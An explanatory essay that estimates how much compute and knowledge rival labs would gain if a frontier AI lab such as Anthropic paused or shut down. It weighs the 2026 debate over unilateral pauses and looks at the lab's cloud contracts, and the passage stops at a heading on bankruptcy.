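# Whether compute or ideas limits how fast rivals could replace a departing AI lab

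## What a frontier AI lab is made of, and what it means for one input to be binding

If a leading AI lab stopped developing more capable models, what would its rivals lack that it had? How much later would they reach the capabilities it was about to reach?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The usual examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When people argue that such a company should stop, a common reply is that competitors would soon fill the gap. That may be right, but it assumes that competitors would either gain the resources the lab used to make progress or were never short of them. Here, a withdrawal means that a lab ends or suspends its work on more capable models, whether or not it keeps selling its existing ones.

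The question became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would change which lab is ahead without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends one-lab pauses in which the lab resumes training if nobody else stops.

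### The inputs

The most visible input is hardware. Large models run on specialized chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, such as Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium. Compute is the field's word for the capacity of these chips once they are running in a data center, where they need cooling, fast links to thousands of other chips, and a lot of electricity. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share offering that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to company figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For scale, 1.9 gigawatts would power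 roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build their own AI products. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use hardware that their parent companies own, and compete for it with search, advertising and cloud customers.

Renting on this scale takes capital. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against $11.6 billion of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $141 billion raised from investors and $131 billion still on hand. But the amended filing showed $895.4 billion of compute commitments and third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that quarter's pace, the commitments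 equal about thirteen years of revenue. To meet them, Anthropic needs investors and customers to keep paying more, and a lab that had left the frontier might not keep them.

A lab also needs people, whose work Anthropic divides into engineering (writing code, standing up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Both kinds of work produce knowledge, some of it recorded in software and documents and some held only in the heads and habits of a team. On the engineering side, for example, Anthropic has a software layer that assigns work to four families of chips across several clouds. The company told investors that this layer took "years of significant investment to build". A rival that took over the same chips would not get the software with them.

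Methods are the design of the neural network, the training procedure, and the order and proportions of the training data. Some methods appear in published papers, but the data usually does not. It now includes much more than text from the web, such as examples that experts write, problems with checkable answers, and synthetic data, which other models generate.

The last input is the lab's own trained models, which it sells and also uses for research. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent guessed that the model Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Rivals have strong models too, so they would lack only the advantage that the departing lab's models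 have over their own.

### Three uses of compute, and a unit for it

Labs use compute for experiments, final training runs, and inference. In an experiment, researchers change something in the training recipe, train a small model, compare it with the old one, and then check whether any gain holds at larger scale. Engineers call the later, larger tests "derisking runs". Epoch AI distinguishes these from the final training run, which produces the version that the lab releases. Inference is running the model for customers, which uses chips every time somebody asks it a question.

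Final training runs take a small part of an AI lab's research spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for which this spending is known or can be estimated. They estimated the cost of training each released model by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the speed the chips probably achieved, then multiplying by a rental price. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Final runs' share of the actual computation would be larger than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after a job has failed.

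Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 split about evenly between R&D and serving customers. Combined with the 2024 figure for final training runs, this implies that a lab with 100 chips would use 50 to serve customers, 5 for final training runs and 45 for experiments and other research. This breakdown is only a rough guide because it mixes data from two years. If a rival took over all 100 chips and used them to serve the customers who came with them, its research would go no faster.

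The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent: the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 at its rated peak speed, which is about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The conversion is simple:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, counting research, training and serving together. It measured compute in H100 equivalents, so 100,000 chips with twice the H100's rated speed count as 200,000.

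| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Chipmakers had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were operating, depending on how long installation takes. The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute.

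H100-equivalents are based on rated peak speed, so they overstate how much useful work some chips do. Nobody reaches the rated peak in practice, and Denain and Wu assumed that the main phase of training reaches 15% to 35% of it. The H800, a variant that Nvidia made for China, counts as a full H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but it does less useful work because its memory and the links between chips are slower. The unit also doesn't account for whether a given team's software runs on the chip at all.

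### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits how fast the work goes. Adding more of it speeds the work up, while adding more of the other inputs does little.

Take a research team with twenty good ideas and enough chips to test five of them this month. It tests five. Double its chips and it tests ten. Double its ideas and it still tests five. Now take a team with chips for twenty tests and only five good ideas. More chips do nothing for this team, but someone who walked in with five more ideas would double its output. In both cases:

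tests completed = min(good ideas, tests the chips allow)

The binding constraint can change. Once the chip-poor team has four times its original chips, it can test all twenty ideas and is then short of ideas. Something similar happens when one stage of a job gets faster and the others don't. If a piece of software takes six hours to write and two to review, a tool that writes it instantly still leaves two hours of work, so the whole job gets only four times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it ran into this limit when Claude was producing most of the code and human review became a new bottleneck.

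Real research is more complicated than a minimum of two numbers, because a team with few chips can run smaller tests or think harder about which ones to run. Economists' formal models of research allow for this kind of partial substitution. But the simple version is enough to show that, after a lab withdraws, what limits its rivals matters much more than what limited the lab. Suppose the chip-poor team closes after testing five of its twenty ideas, and the chip-rich team is the remaining rival. The closed team's chips are of no use to that rival, but its fifteen untested ideas would quadruple the rival's output. If the chip-rich team closed instead, its chips would be the valuable part of what it left behind.

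### The compute view and the ideas view

On the compute view, every serious lab has more experiments to try than chips to run them on, and chips can move between labs. When one lab stops, the others rent its capacity and run much the same experiments, so the frontier gets to much the same place only a little later.

Anthropic describes research in a similar way. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between is "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a lab can run at once and how quickly the results come back. It also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and initiatives than the company has the capacity to pursue. Both claims need some discounting. Anthropic's essay argues that AI can automate most of AI research, which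 is easier to argue if research is mostly trial and error. "Capacity" also includes people's time and attention as well as chips.

Chip prices and rental deals are better evidence that chips are scarce and can move between competing labs. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen about 30% that year. It also described a deal in which xAI, Elon Musk's company (SpaceXAI in the table), rented Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds around 300,000 H100-equivalents. The price rise is weaker support for the view as a whole. It shows that labs want more chips, but not that they want them for experiments, since customers' demand for coding tools and agents was growing explosively at the same time.

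On the ideas view, rivals get the chips but are slower because they lack the knowledge that made them productive. They spend compute retesting approaches the departing lab had already found to be dead ends. They also lose what they would have learned from its future discoveries. Anthropic gives this view some support too, saying that people still have the advantage over its models in research taste and judgment: choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

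The two views are harder to separate than they look, because labs produce knowledge partly by using compute. Epoch AI points out that labs with few chips might have better ideas than richer ones, and cites two inventions of the Chinese lab DeepSeek: MLA, which shrinks the memory a model needs while it reads and writes, and GRPO, a way of training a model by trial and error that uses less compute. But testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes a lot of chips, which gives richer labs an advantage. Denain and Wu observe that if most R&D compute goes on learning what works, a competitor who learns the answers from the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Without those answers, the competitor would have to repeat much of the search. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings in their own figures, expecting followers to devote a larger share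 of their compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and a sample of three companies settles very little.

Each view combines a claim about what rivals lack with a claim about what they would get from the departing lab. The second claim could be wrong for both chips and knowledge, because the lab might keep its contracts and staff, and neither resource would then reach rivals quickly. In the version of a pause that Irving prefers, nobody is fired, and people move to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That would keep most of the knowledge inside the company, and probably many of the chips. Rivals would then carry on with what they already had, and the delay would depend on how far behind they were and how much they had been learning from the lab that stopped.

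The lab's chips and knowledge could also both pass to rivals quickly, if the company breaks up, its suppliers rent the chips to the next bidder, and its researchers take what they know to other labs. In that case the delay in replacing the lab could be close to zero. It might even be negative, since labs that keep secrets from one another presumably duplicate many experiments, and a rival that absorbed both the chips and the people could avoid that duplication.

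## Deciding what kind of withdrawal is meant and how much capacity it frees

How a lab departs largely determines whether its chips and people reach its rivals. A company that stops training new models but keeps its customers still needs most of its data centers, while a company that closes needs none. People who argue over whether a lab should "stop" often mean different things by the word.

### Five kinds of withdrawal

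The mildest kind of withdrawal is a pause in training while products stay on sale. The supporter of a pause in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the writer Scott Alexander's blog, has roughly this in mind. Companies would hold off on training new AIs but continue inference on existing ones. The lab keeps its cloud contracts, staff and trained models, and customers may notice nothing for months. Something close to this happened in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. By September, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they carried out investigations; both kept selling their models.

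A conditional pause starts the same way, except that the lab announces it will resume if others don't join. To be able to resume, it has to keep its researchers and can't sign its data centers over to someone else for several years. At most it could rent out spare capacity for a few weeks or months. Its trained models, including any it hasn't released, stay inside the company as the starting point for the next ones.

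In a full shutdown the lab stops selling as well. Its chips fall idle, its staff look for other jobs, and its suppliers have to find new customers and try to recover whatever the lab still owes them. The company could delete its trained models, sell them to pay its creditors, or publish them for anyone to run.

After a sale to a rival, the buyer owns the models at once. It takes over the contracts if the suppliers agree, and it makes offers to the staff. Some will refuse, especially those who joined the smaller lab because they distrusted the larger one. The frontier then has one fewer company, but most of the resources remain.

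A stop ordered by a government could resemble any of these, and its effect on rivals depends on whom it covers. If the order names one lab, that lab's chips and staff can move to competitors much as they could after a voluntary stop, unless the order forbids it. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a broader scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the related work, the other developers learn of it and pause too, and everyone resumes once safety precautions meet certain thresholds. The strictest of the paper's four versions would legally require both the tests and the pause. Every lab under such a law would stop the same work at the same time, so no domestic rival could use the freed chips for it, though labs abroad might.

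Governments can also make a pause conditional. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Chips and staff would have to stay ready throughout, as they would in a single company's conditional pause.

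### The dispute of autumn 2026

At the end of October, in *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) attacked the most sweeping version of stopping, which he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He attributes three demands to its supporters: companies that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously should stop whatever their competitors do, employees who take it seriously should quit whatever their role, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others race on. He objects that these demands come "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

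Alexander's first choice is a global pause. As a fallback, he defends what he calls Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can and agree to stop together just short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They then "burn the lead" by doing alignment research, with help from the very advanced models they have by then, until the next company catches up. A company with a six-month lead that stopped today would have only today's weaker models to help during those six months.

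This accounting treats the lead as a fixed amount of time, so the racing companies arrive when they would have anyway, whatever happens to the leader's chips and researchers. But if a shutdown gave rivals those chips, the six months would shrink, and Alexander's case against stopping would get stronger. If the rivals had been relying partly on the leader's discoveries, they would slow down once it stopped, and his case would get weaker. The pause at the end of Plan C is a withdrawal too, so it raises the same question. The lead may also be much shorter than in his examples. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks the current situation points to Anthropic having less than a month of lead when the moment comes.

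*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes SURA from the employee's side as leaving the company immediately, then explaining your concerns to the world's media and governments. Its author is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who thinks Plan C amounts in practice to ordinary racing. Someone who quits over such concerns is unlikely to take a job at a less careful competitor, but the owner of the chips will usually rent them to whoever pays. So a lab that closed out of conviction might pass on more of its compute than of its knowledge to rivals, though colleagues who didn't share the conviction could still join them.

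Three days after Alexander's post, Irving replied that it attacked a strawman. He thinks Alexander should have addressed Irving's own plan, a conditional pause with staff moved to alignment and product work. He adds that the company can define this pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which makes it much easier to carry out than one that several companies have to define together. Irving allows two scopes for the pause, which is the most important detail for compute. The lab could stop all frontier training runs, either alone or along with all small-scale capabilities research. The wider scope would free several times as many chips.

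Under either scope, product work makes the existing models more useful, which should bring in customers and increase inference, and alignment research needs its own experiments. Irving's plan therefore creates new uses for the compute it takes away from training. He grants that a conditional pause is in one respect harder to get than a plain one, because the company has to promise to act on ambiguous, game-theoretic evidence, which companies tend not to do. A company that couldn't tell whether its competitors were about to join the pause would presumably hold its chips and staff in reserve for longer.

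Antitrust law is less of an obstacle for a lab that pauses alone than for the joint pause in Plan C, which would need an agreement between companies. A Lawfare article explains that a voluntary pause raises little antitrust concern because a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, requires such an agreement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical differences between the camps are smaller than they look. He expects that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but that reasonable ones would probably help it. He also lists the assumptions that, on Alexander's account, SURA depends on, including that racing burns valuable time, meaning that a lab's work brings dangerous AI closer. That assumption depends on how fully rivals would replace a departing lab, because if they would make up for all of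 its work, the lab burns no time by staying.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes analogies that Alexander later used to defend himself. He compared SURA to asking a country at war to surrender, and to asking a nuclear power to disarm while its enemies keep their weapons. The analogies differ in whether the rival gains resources. A sale to a rival is like the surrender, in which a country hands over its territory and factories. A training pause is closer to the disarmament, which leaves the enemy's arsenal the same size, since competitors gain in relative position without getting any chips. Pace prefers examples such as a militia that plans to overthrow a government before the drug cartels can. In that case, the militia adds a danger of its own, and stopping it doesn't make the cartels any stronger.

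### Counting the chips

The compute that a withdrawal frees is the product of three numbers:

compute freed = the lab's total compute × the share doing the work that stops × the fraction of that share the lab doesn't put to another use

The first number is the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, against about 1.7 million for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure comes from power capacity that the company disclosed, but the evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It includes an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus in Indiana, which amount to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. Both totals exclude the chips that cloud companies use to run the labs' models for their own customers, which would add about 25% to each. Anthropic had between 7% and 10%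 of the AI compute operating worldwide at the time.

These figures are a year old. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch expected their compute to grow about fourfold over 2026, while the world's roughly tripled. Fourfold growth would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic to 4.8 million. The Anthropic number could be too low, because the company's power capacity would rise about fourfold, from 1.4 gigawatts to 5 or 6, and newer chips do more work per watt. Five million H100-equivalents is a reasonable round figure for Anthropic at the end of 2026, and would be at least a tenth of the world's working AI compute.

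The best available guide to the second number is the rough split from OpenAI's figures, in which 50 of every 100 chips serve customers, 5 do final training runs and 45 do other research. The 5 could be higher at other labs. If final runs took 22.6% of the 50 chips not serving customers, as at MiniMax, it would be 11, although Denain and Wu found that MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without the training of its Hailuo video models. They measured spending rather than computation, which suits this purpose because a rival that takes over chips pays for them by the hour and can use every hour, however busy the previous user kept them.

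A pause in final training runs alone would interrupt 5% of Anthropic's compute, or about 60,000 H100-equivalents at its 2025 size (1.19 million × 0.05) and 250,000 at its projected 2026 size. Stopping capabilities research as well would raise the share, but to less than 50%, because the half of compute used for research includes alignment experiments that would continue. A full shutdown would interrupt everything, but the lab's customers would go elsewhere. If they took the same amount of work to competitors, serving them would require about half of the freed chips.

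| Withdrawal by Anthropic | H100-equivalents taken off their current work, end of 2025 | The same, projected for end of 2026 | What could reach rivals' research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in final training runs | 60,000 | 250,000 | Almost nothing while customers want more capacity |
| Pause in all capability research | Up to 595,000 | Up to 2.5 million | Whatever alignment work and customers leave over |
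| Conditional pause | 60,000 to 595,000 | 250,000 to 2.5 million | Almost nothing, because the lab needs the chips back |
| Full shutdown | 1.19 million | 5 million | About half, if the customers move to rivals |
| Sale to a rival | 1.19 million | 5 million | About half, all of it to the buyer |
| Government stop covering every lab | As for a pause, at each lab | As for a pause, at each lab | Nothing under the same law, possibly something abroad |

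The relative size of these gains depends on how much compute the rivals already have. Epoch AI estimates that the other four developers it covers together had about 4.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they also used half for research, their research compute was about 2.5 million. If the four labs had received the entire research half of Anthropic's compute after a full shutdown, their research compute would have grown by 24%. The chips freed by a pause in final runs would have added 2.4%. A sale would concentrate the gain in one lab. If OpenAI had bought Anthropic, OpenAI's research compute would have grown by about 68%.

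The third number, the fraction that the lab doesn't reuse, determines whether a pause frees any capacity. For Anthropic in 2026 it was probably close to zero, because the company was short of chips and would have used any idle training chips to serve customers. The full yearly price of its deal for the Colossus data centers was more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid well above the usual price. Its annualized revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter.

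Customers would soon take up the chips freed by a pause in final training runs. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Suppose the compute needed to serve customers grew at the same rate and no new chips arrived. If customers started out using 50 of every 100 chips, they would need 55 after about three weeks, which would use up everything the pause had freed. After five and a half months they would need all 100, leaving none for research. Revenue is only a loose guide to chip use, because prices change and software gets more efficient, and customers might leave models that had stopped improving. But even at a third of that growth rate, customers would be using all the freed chips within about ten weeks.

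A lab with fewer customers would have more compute to spare, and might be able to pass it on without withdrawing. xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites at the end of 2025, and its lease to Anthropic covered more than half of them. xAI kept competing, and planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million. The lease moved more compute between competing labs than Anthropic would free by pausing final training runs at its projected 2026 size. It also means that a pause at Anthropic could return compute to a rival. If Anthropic wanted to cut back, its most expensive rented capacity would be an obvious place to start, and the owner of Colossus is a frontier lab that could use the chips itself.

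The count so far covers only chips already running. A lab that stops improving its models may also stop expanding, which would leave the capacity it would have added to others. If Anthropic had frozen its compute at the end of 2025, it would have left others about 3.8 million H100-equivalents of 2026 growth, more than three times what it was running. This could happen even in a training pause that freed no existing chips, if customer demand leveled off. The amount of capacity involved also rises each year that the leading labs grow faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years. How much of its planned growth a lab could give up depends on the contracts it has already signed.

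## Who controls the data-center contracts when a lab withdraws

Anthropic owns few of the chips it runs on, so in most cases it couldn't simply hand them to a competitor. It uses them under contracts, the largest of which run until 2033 or 2036, and it must pay even if it leaves the chips idle. The suppliers own the chips but can't simply take them back while Anthropic keeps paying. A rival could get them within months if Anthropic agreed to give them up or ran out of money. Otherwise, Anthropic could keep them for years.

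### Four ways to hold compute

The simplest case is a lab whose parent company owns the data centers, as at Google and Meta. If Google DeepMind stopped training, Google could offer the chips to its cloud customers the same day without outside approval.

An independent lab usually buys time on machines that belong to a cloud company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of the money for this computing however little its customers use its models. The largest contracts contain a minimum commitment, also known as take-or-pay. If the minimum for some period is $10 billion and the lab uses $6 billion of computing, it owes another $4 billion, called a true-up. As long as the lab pays, the supplier can't give other customers the capacity it has reserved for the lab. But a promise to spend a certain sum doesn't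 always reserve particular chips, and a supplier that hasn't reserved any may be free to rent out whatever the lab leaves unused.

Either company can cancel Anthropic's rental from SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). After a cancellation, SpaceXAI can rent the chips to anyone.

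Leasing chips with borrowed money involves more parties. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic promised to lease more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs for five years. Based on that promise, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. AI XPV buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic, and repays the investors from the rent. Anthropic controls the racks while it pays. If it defaults, Broadcom, the chip company that supplies the racks, can take over the lease or arrange a sale, so it largely decides who gets them. Broadcom also covers most of the senior lenders' remaining losses.

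The buildings that will house these machines have separate owners and lenders. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites, TeraWulf, the developer, owns the data center, a cloud company called Fluidstack rents it, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can take over the lease or pay to end it. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own. After a default, Broadcom might control the racks and Google might control the building, so a new user would need either an agreement with both companies or somewhere else to put the racks.

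Anthropic also has a program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini describes this as essentially standing up its own data centers, though it is closer to leasing than to owning. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company secures data-center space early but waits to commit to chips until it has a better idea of what it needs. If it withdrew between those two steps, it could leave the chips for others to buy but would still hold the space.

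### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations come to $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The figure is from the November 10, 2026 amendment to the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic published the statement on October 26 and first amended it on November 2. It took effect on November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares (Anthropic, 2026).

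Minimum commitments to three cloud companies account for $276.2 billion of this. The sums and dates below come from the November 2 amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach |
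| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, or, for certain blocks of capacity, if it hasn't delivered them |

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) reports that the exit conditions were still in place on November 10. None of them covers a customer that has decided to stop training. Spread evenly over each contract's term, the three minimums total about $34 billion a year.

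About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain because it belongs to arrangements that one side can already end, or that won't begin until some condition is met, such as the supplier finding money, a building or a permit. Anthropic cannot cancel all of it at will, since many of the conditions depend on the supplier. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

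Much of the $900.9 billion pays for capacity that doesn't exist yet. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. These sums can't be converted exactly into chips, because a chip running today may have years of payments left. But compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of about $39 billion a year. If payments roughly track use, a good part of the $70.7 billion is for chips that will arrive during those twelve months.

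The largest blocks of new capacity come later. Anthropic's 2026 agreements include up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from Google and Broadcom, according to a funding announcement posted by the investor GIC. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Anthropic on the TPU agreement, expects the first of that TPU capacity in 2027 (*Anthropic multi-gigawatt compute transaction*). For comparison, forecasters expected Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts in total by the end of 2026.

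Anthropic's filing gives sums and dates, but whether a lab can pass on its capacity depends on the wording of each contract. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic may transfer those cloud contracts or resell the capacity, or whether the suppliers may rent out what it leaves unused. The chip lease may contain a rule on subletting leased racks, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements. Anthropic's prospectus also doesn't name the cloud company Akamai, although *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, found in Akamai's own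 filings.

Much less is public about OpenAI. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for it, most with no disclosed cancellation terms, so anyone repeating this analysis for OpenAI would have to guess how long it could keep its chips.

### If the lab pays and keeps the capacity

Suppose Anthropic stops training but keeps paying for its chips and leaves them idle. If the suppliers have reserved the chips for Anthropic, rivals would not get them until 2033 or later. If they haven't, Google could collect the true-up from Anthropic and rent the same TPUs to someone else, perhaps within days, which is faster than chips would reach the market by any other route. Without the missing contracts, we can't tell which of these would happen.

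Idle chips are also very expensive. The three minimums alone average $34 billion a year, which few companies could justify paying for chips they weren't using. Anthropic's board would have more freedom than most to make those payments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with its stated mission and the interests of other people its conduct affects. A trust with no financial stake can generally choose most of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most other matters, so outside investors would find it hard to force a change of policy. But even with about $130 billion on hand in September, before the share offering, Anthropic couldn't have met payments on this scale for long without revenue.

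Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, as rent for chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt. As long as Anthropic met the conditions for issuing the notes, it could keep those chips for some time without paying cash rent.

A lab owes the minimum payment in its contract whether or not it uses the chips. Using them up to that minimum adds almost no cost, so it makes more sense than leaving them idle. Unless the contract ties the chips to a particular use, the lab can move them from training to safety research or serving customers without permission. A lab that pauses will therefore probably keep most of its capacity, and the claim that its chips pass to rivals within months will be wrong as long as it can pay.

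A government order to stop training might not release the lab from its contracts. American courts sometimes excuse a company from a contract when a new law makes performance illegal or destroys the contract's main purpose. An order against training wouldn't make it illegal to pay Google for computing, and the lab could still use the chips to run its existing models, so Google would have a strong case for its money. An order that also shut down the products would give the lab a better argument, though the dispute could take years to settle in court.

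### If the lab passes the capacity on

A lab that wants to recover some of its costs could look for a subtenant. Under American law, a company can usually transfer its rights under a contract unless the contract forbids it or the change would put a much heavier burden on the other side. If the new user fails to pay, the supplier can still demand the money from the original customer, unless the supplier has agreed to a novation, which releases that customer and puts the new one in its place.

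Most large commercial contracts require the supplier's consent to a transfer. Amazon's standard cloud agreement does, although a customer that commits $110 billion negotiates its own terms. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that nearly every state has adopted, a transfer of leased equipment can take effect even if the lease forbids it, but the owner may then be able to cancel the lease or claim damages. A rival that wanted to run a training job for months would be unlikely to accept chips on those terms.

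With the supplier's consent, subletting could take a few months or less. The lab would also keep some control over who uses the chips. A lab that withdrew because it thought frontier training was dangerous could refuse other frontier labs and rent to drug companies instead. This would limit frontier labs' access to compute less than it seems to, because a drug company that moved onto Anthropic's chips would stop renting chips elsewhere, and a frontier lab could rent those.

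Settling with the supplier is simpler because it involves only two parties. The lab gives back its capacity, and the supplier cancels some or all of the remaining debt. How quickly they agree depends mostly on the current rental price of chips. Suppose a lab pays $100 million a month under a contract with four years left. If the same chips would now rent for $130 million, the supplier gains $30 million a month by taking them back and might even pay the lab to leave early. If they would rent for only $70 million, the supplier loses $30 million a month, or $1.44 billion over the four years, and will want close to that amount to release the lab.

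In late 2026 suppliers had good reason to want their chips back. Rijo reported that Anthropic told investors the $5.0 billion of short-term compute in its third-quarter costs was significantly more expensive than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Part of that gap would exist in any market, since customers who commit for years get a discount. Still, a supplier that could re-rent the same chips at a higher price would have little reason to delay. In a tight market, suppliers could probably re-rent existing cloud capacity within months, and possibly within weeks. Leased racks would take longer, because AI XPV's lenders and Broadcom would also have to be satisfied, and the building has its own chain of leases.

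Much of the computing capacity Anthropic uses belongs to its rivals or their suppliers, who could use it for something else once Anthropic's contracts ended. Google could move returned TPUs to its Gemini models without signing a contract with anyone. Amazon and Microsoft also build AI models, and both supply OpenAI, which has committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud alone. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" even while it remains a customer. These companies might not use all the returned chips for research, since they also have cloud customers waiting for chips.

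If another company bought the whole lab by acquiring its shares, the contracts would stay with the same legal entity, so a ban on transferring them often wouldn't apply. Suppliers sometimes add a change-of-control clause, which lets them object to a new owner. Whether Anthropic's cloud contracts contain one isn't public. Without such a clause, a rival could use the lab's chips from the day the purchase closed, though regulators might take many months to approve the deal.

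### If the lab goes bankrupt

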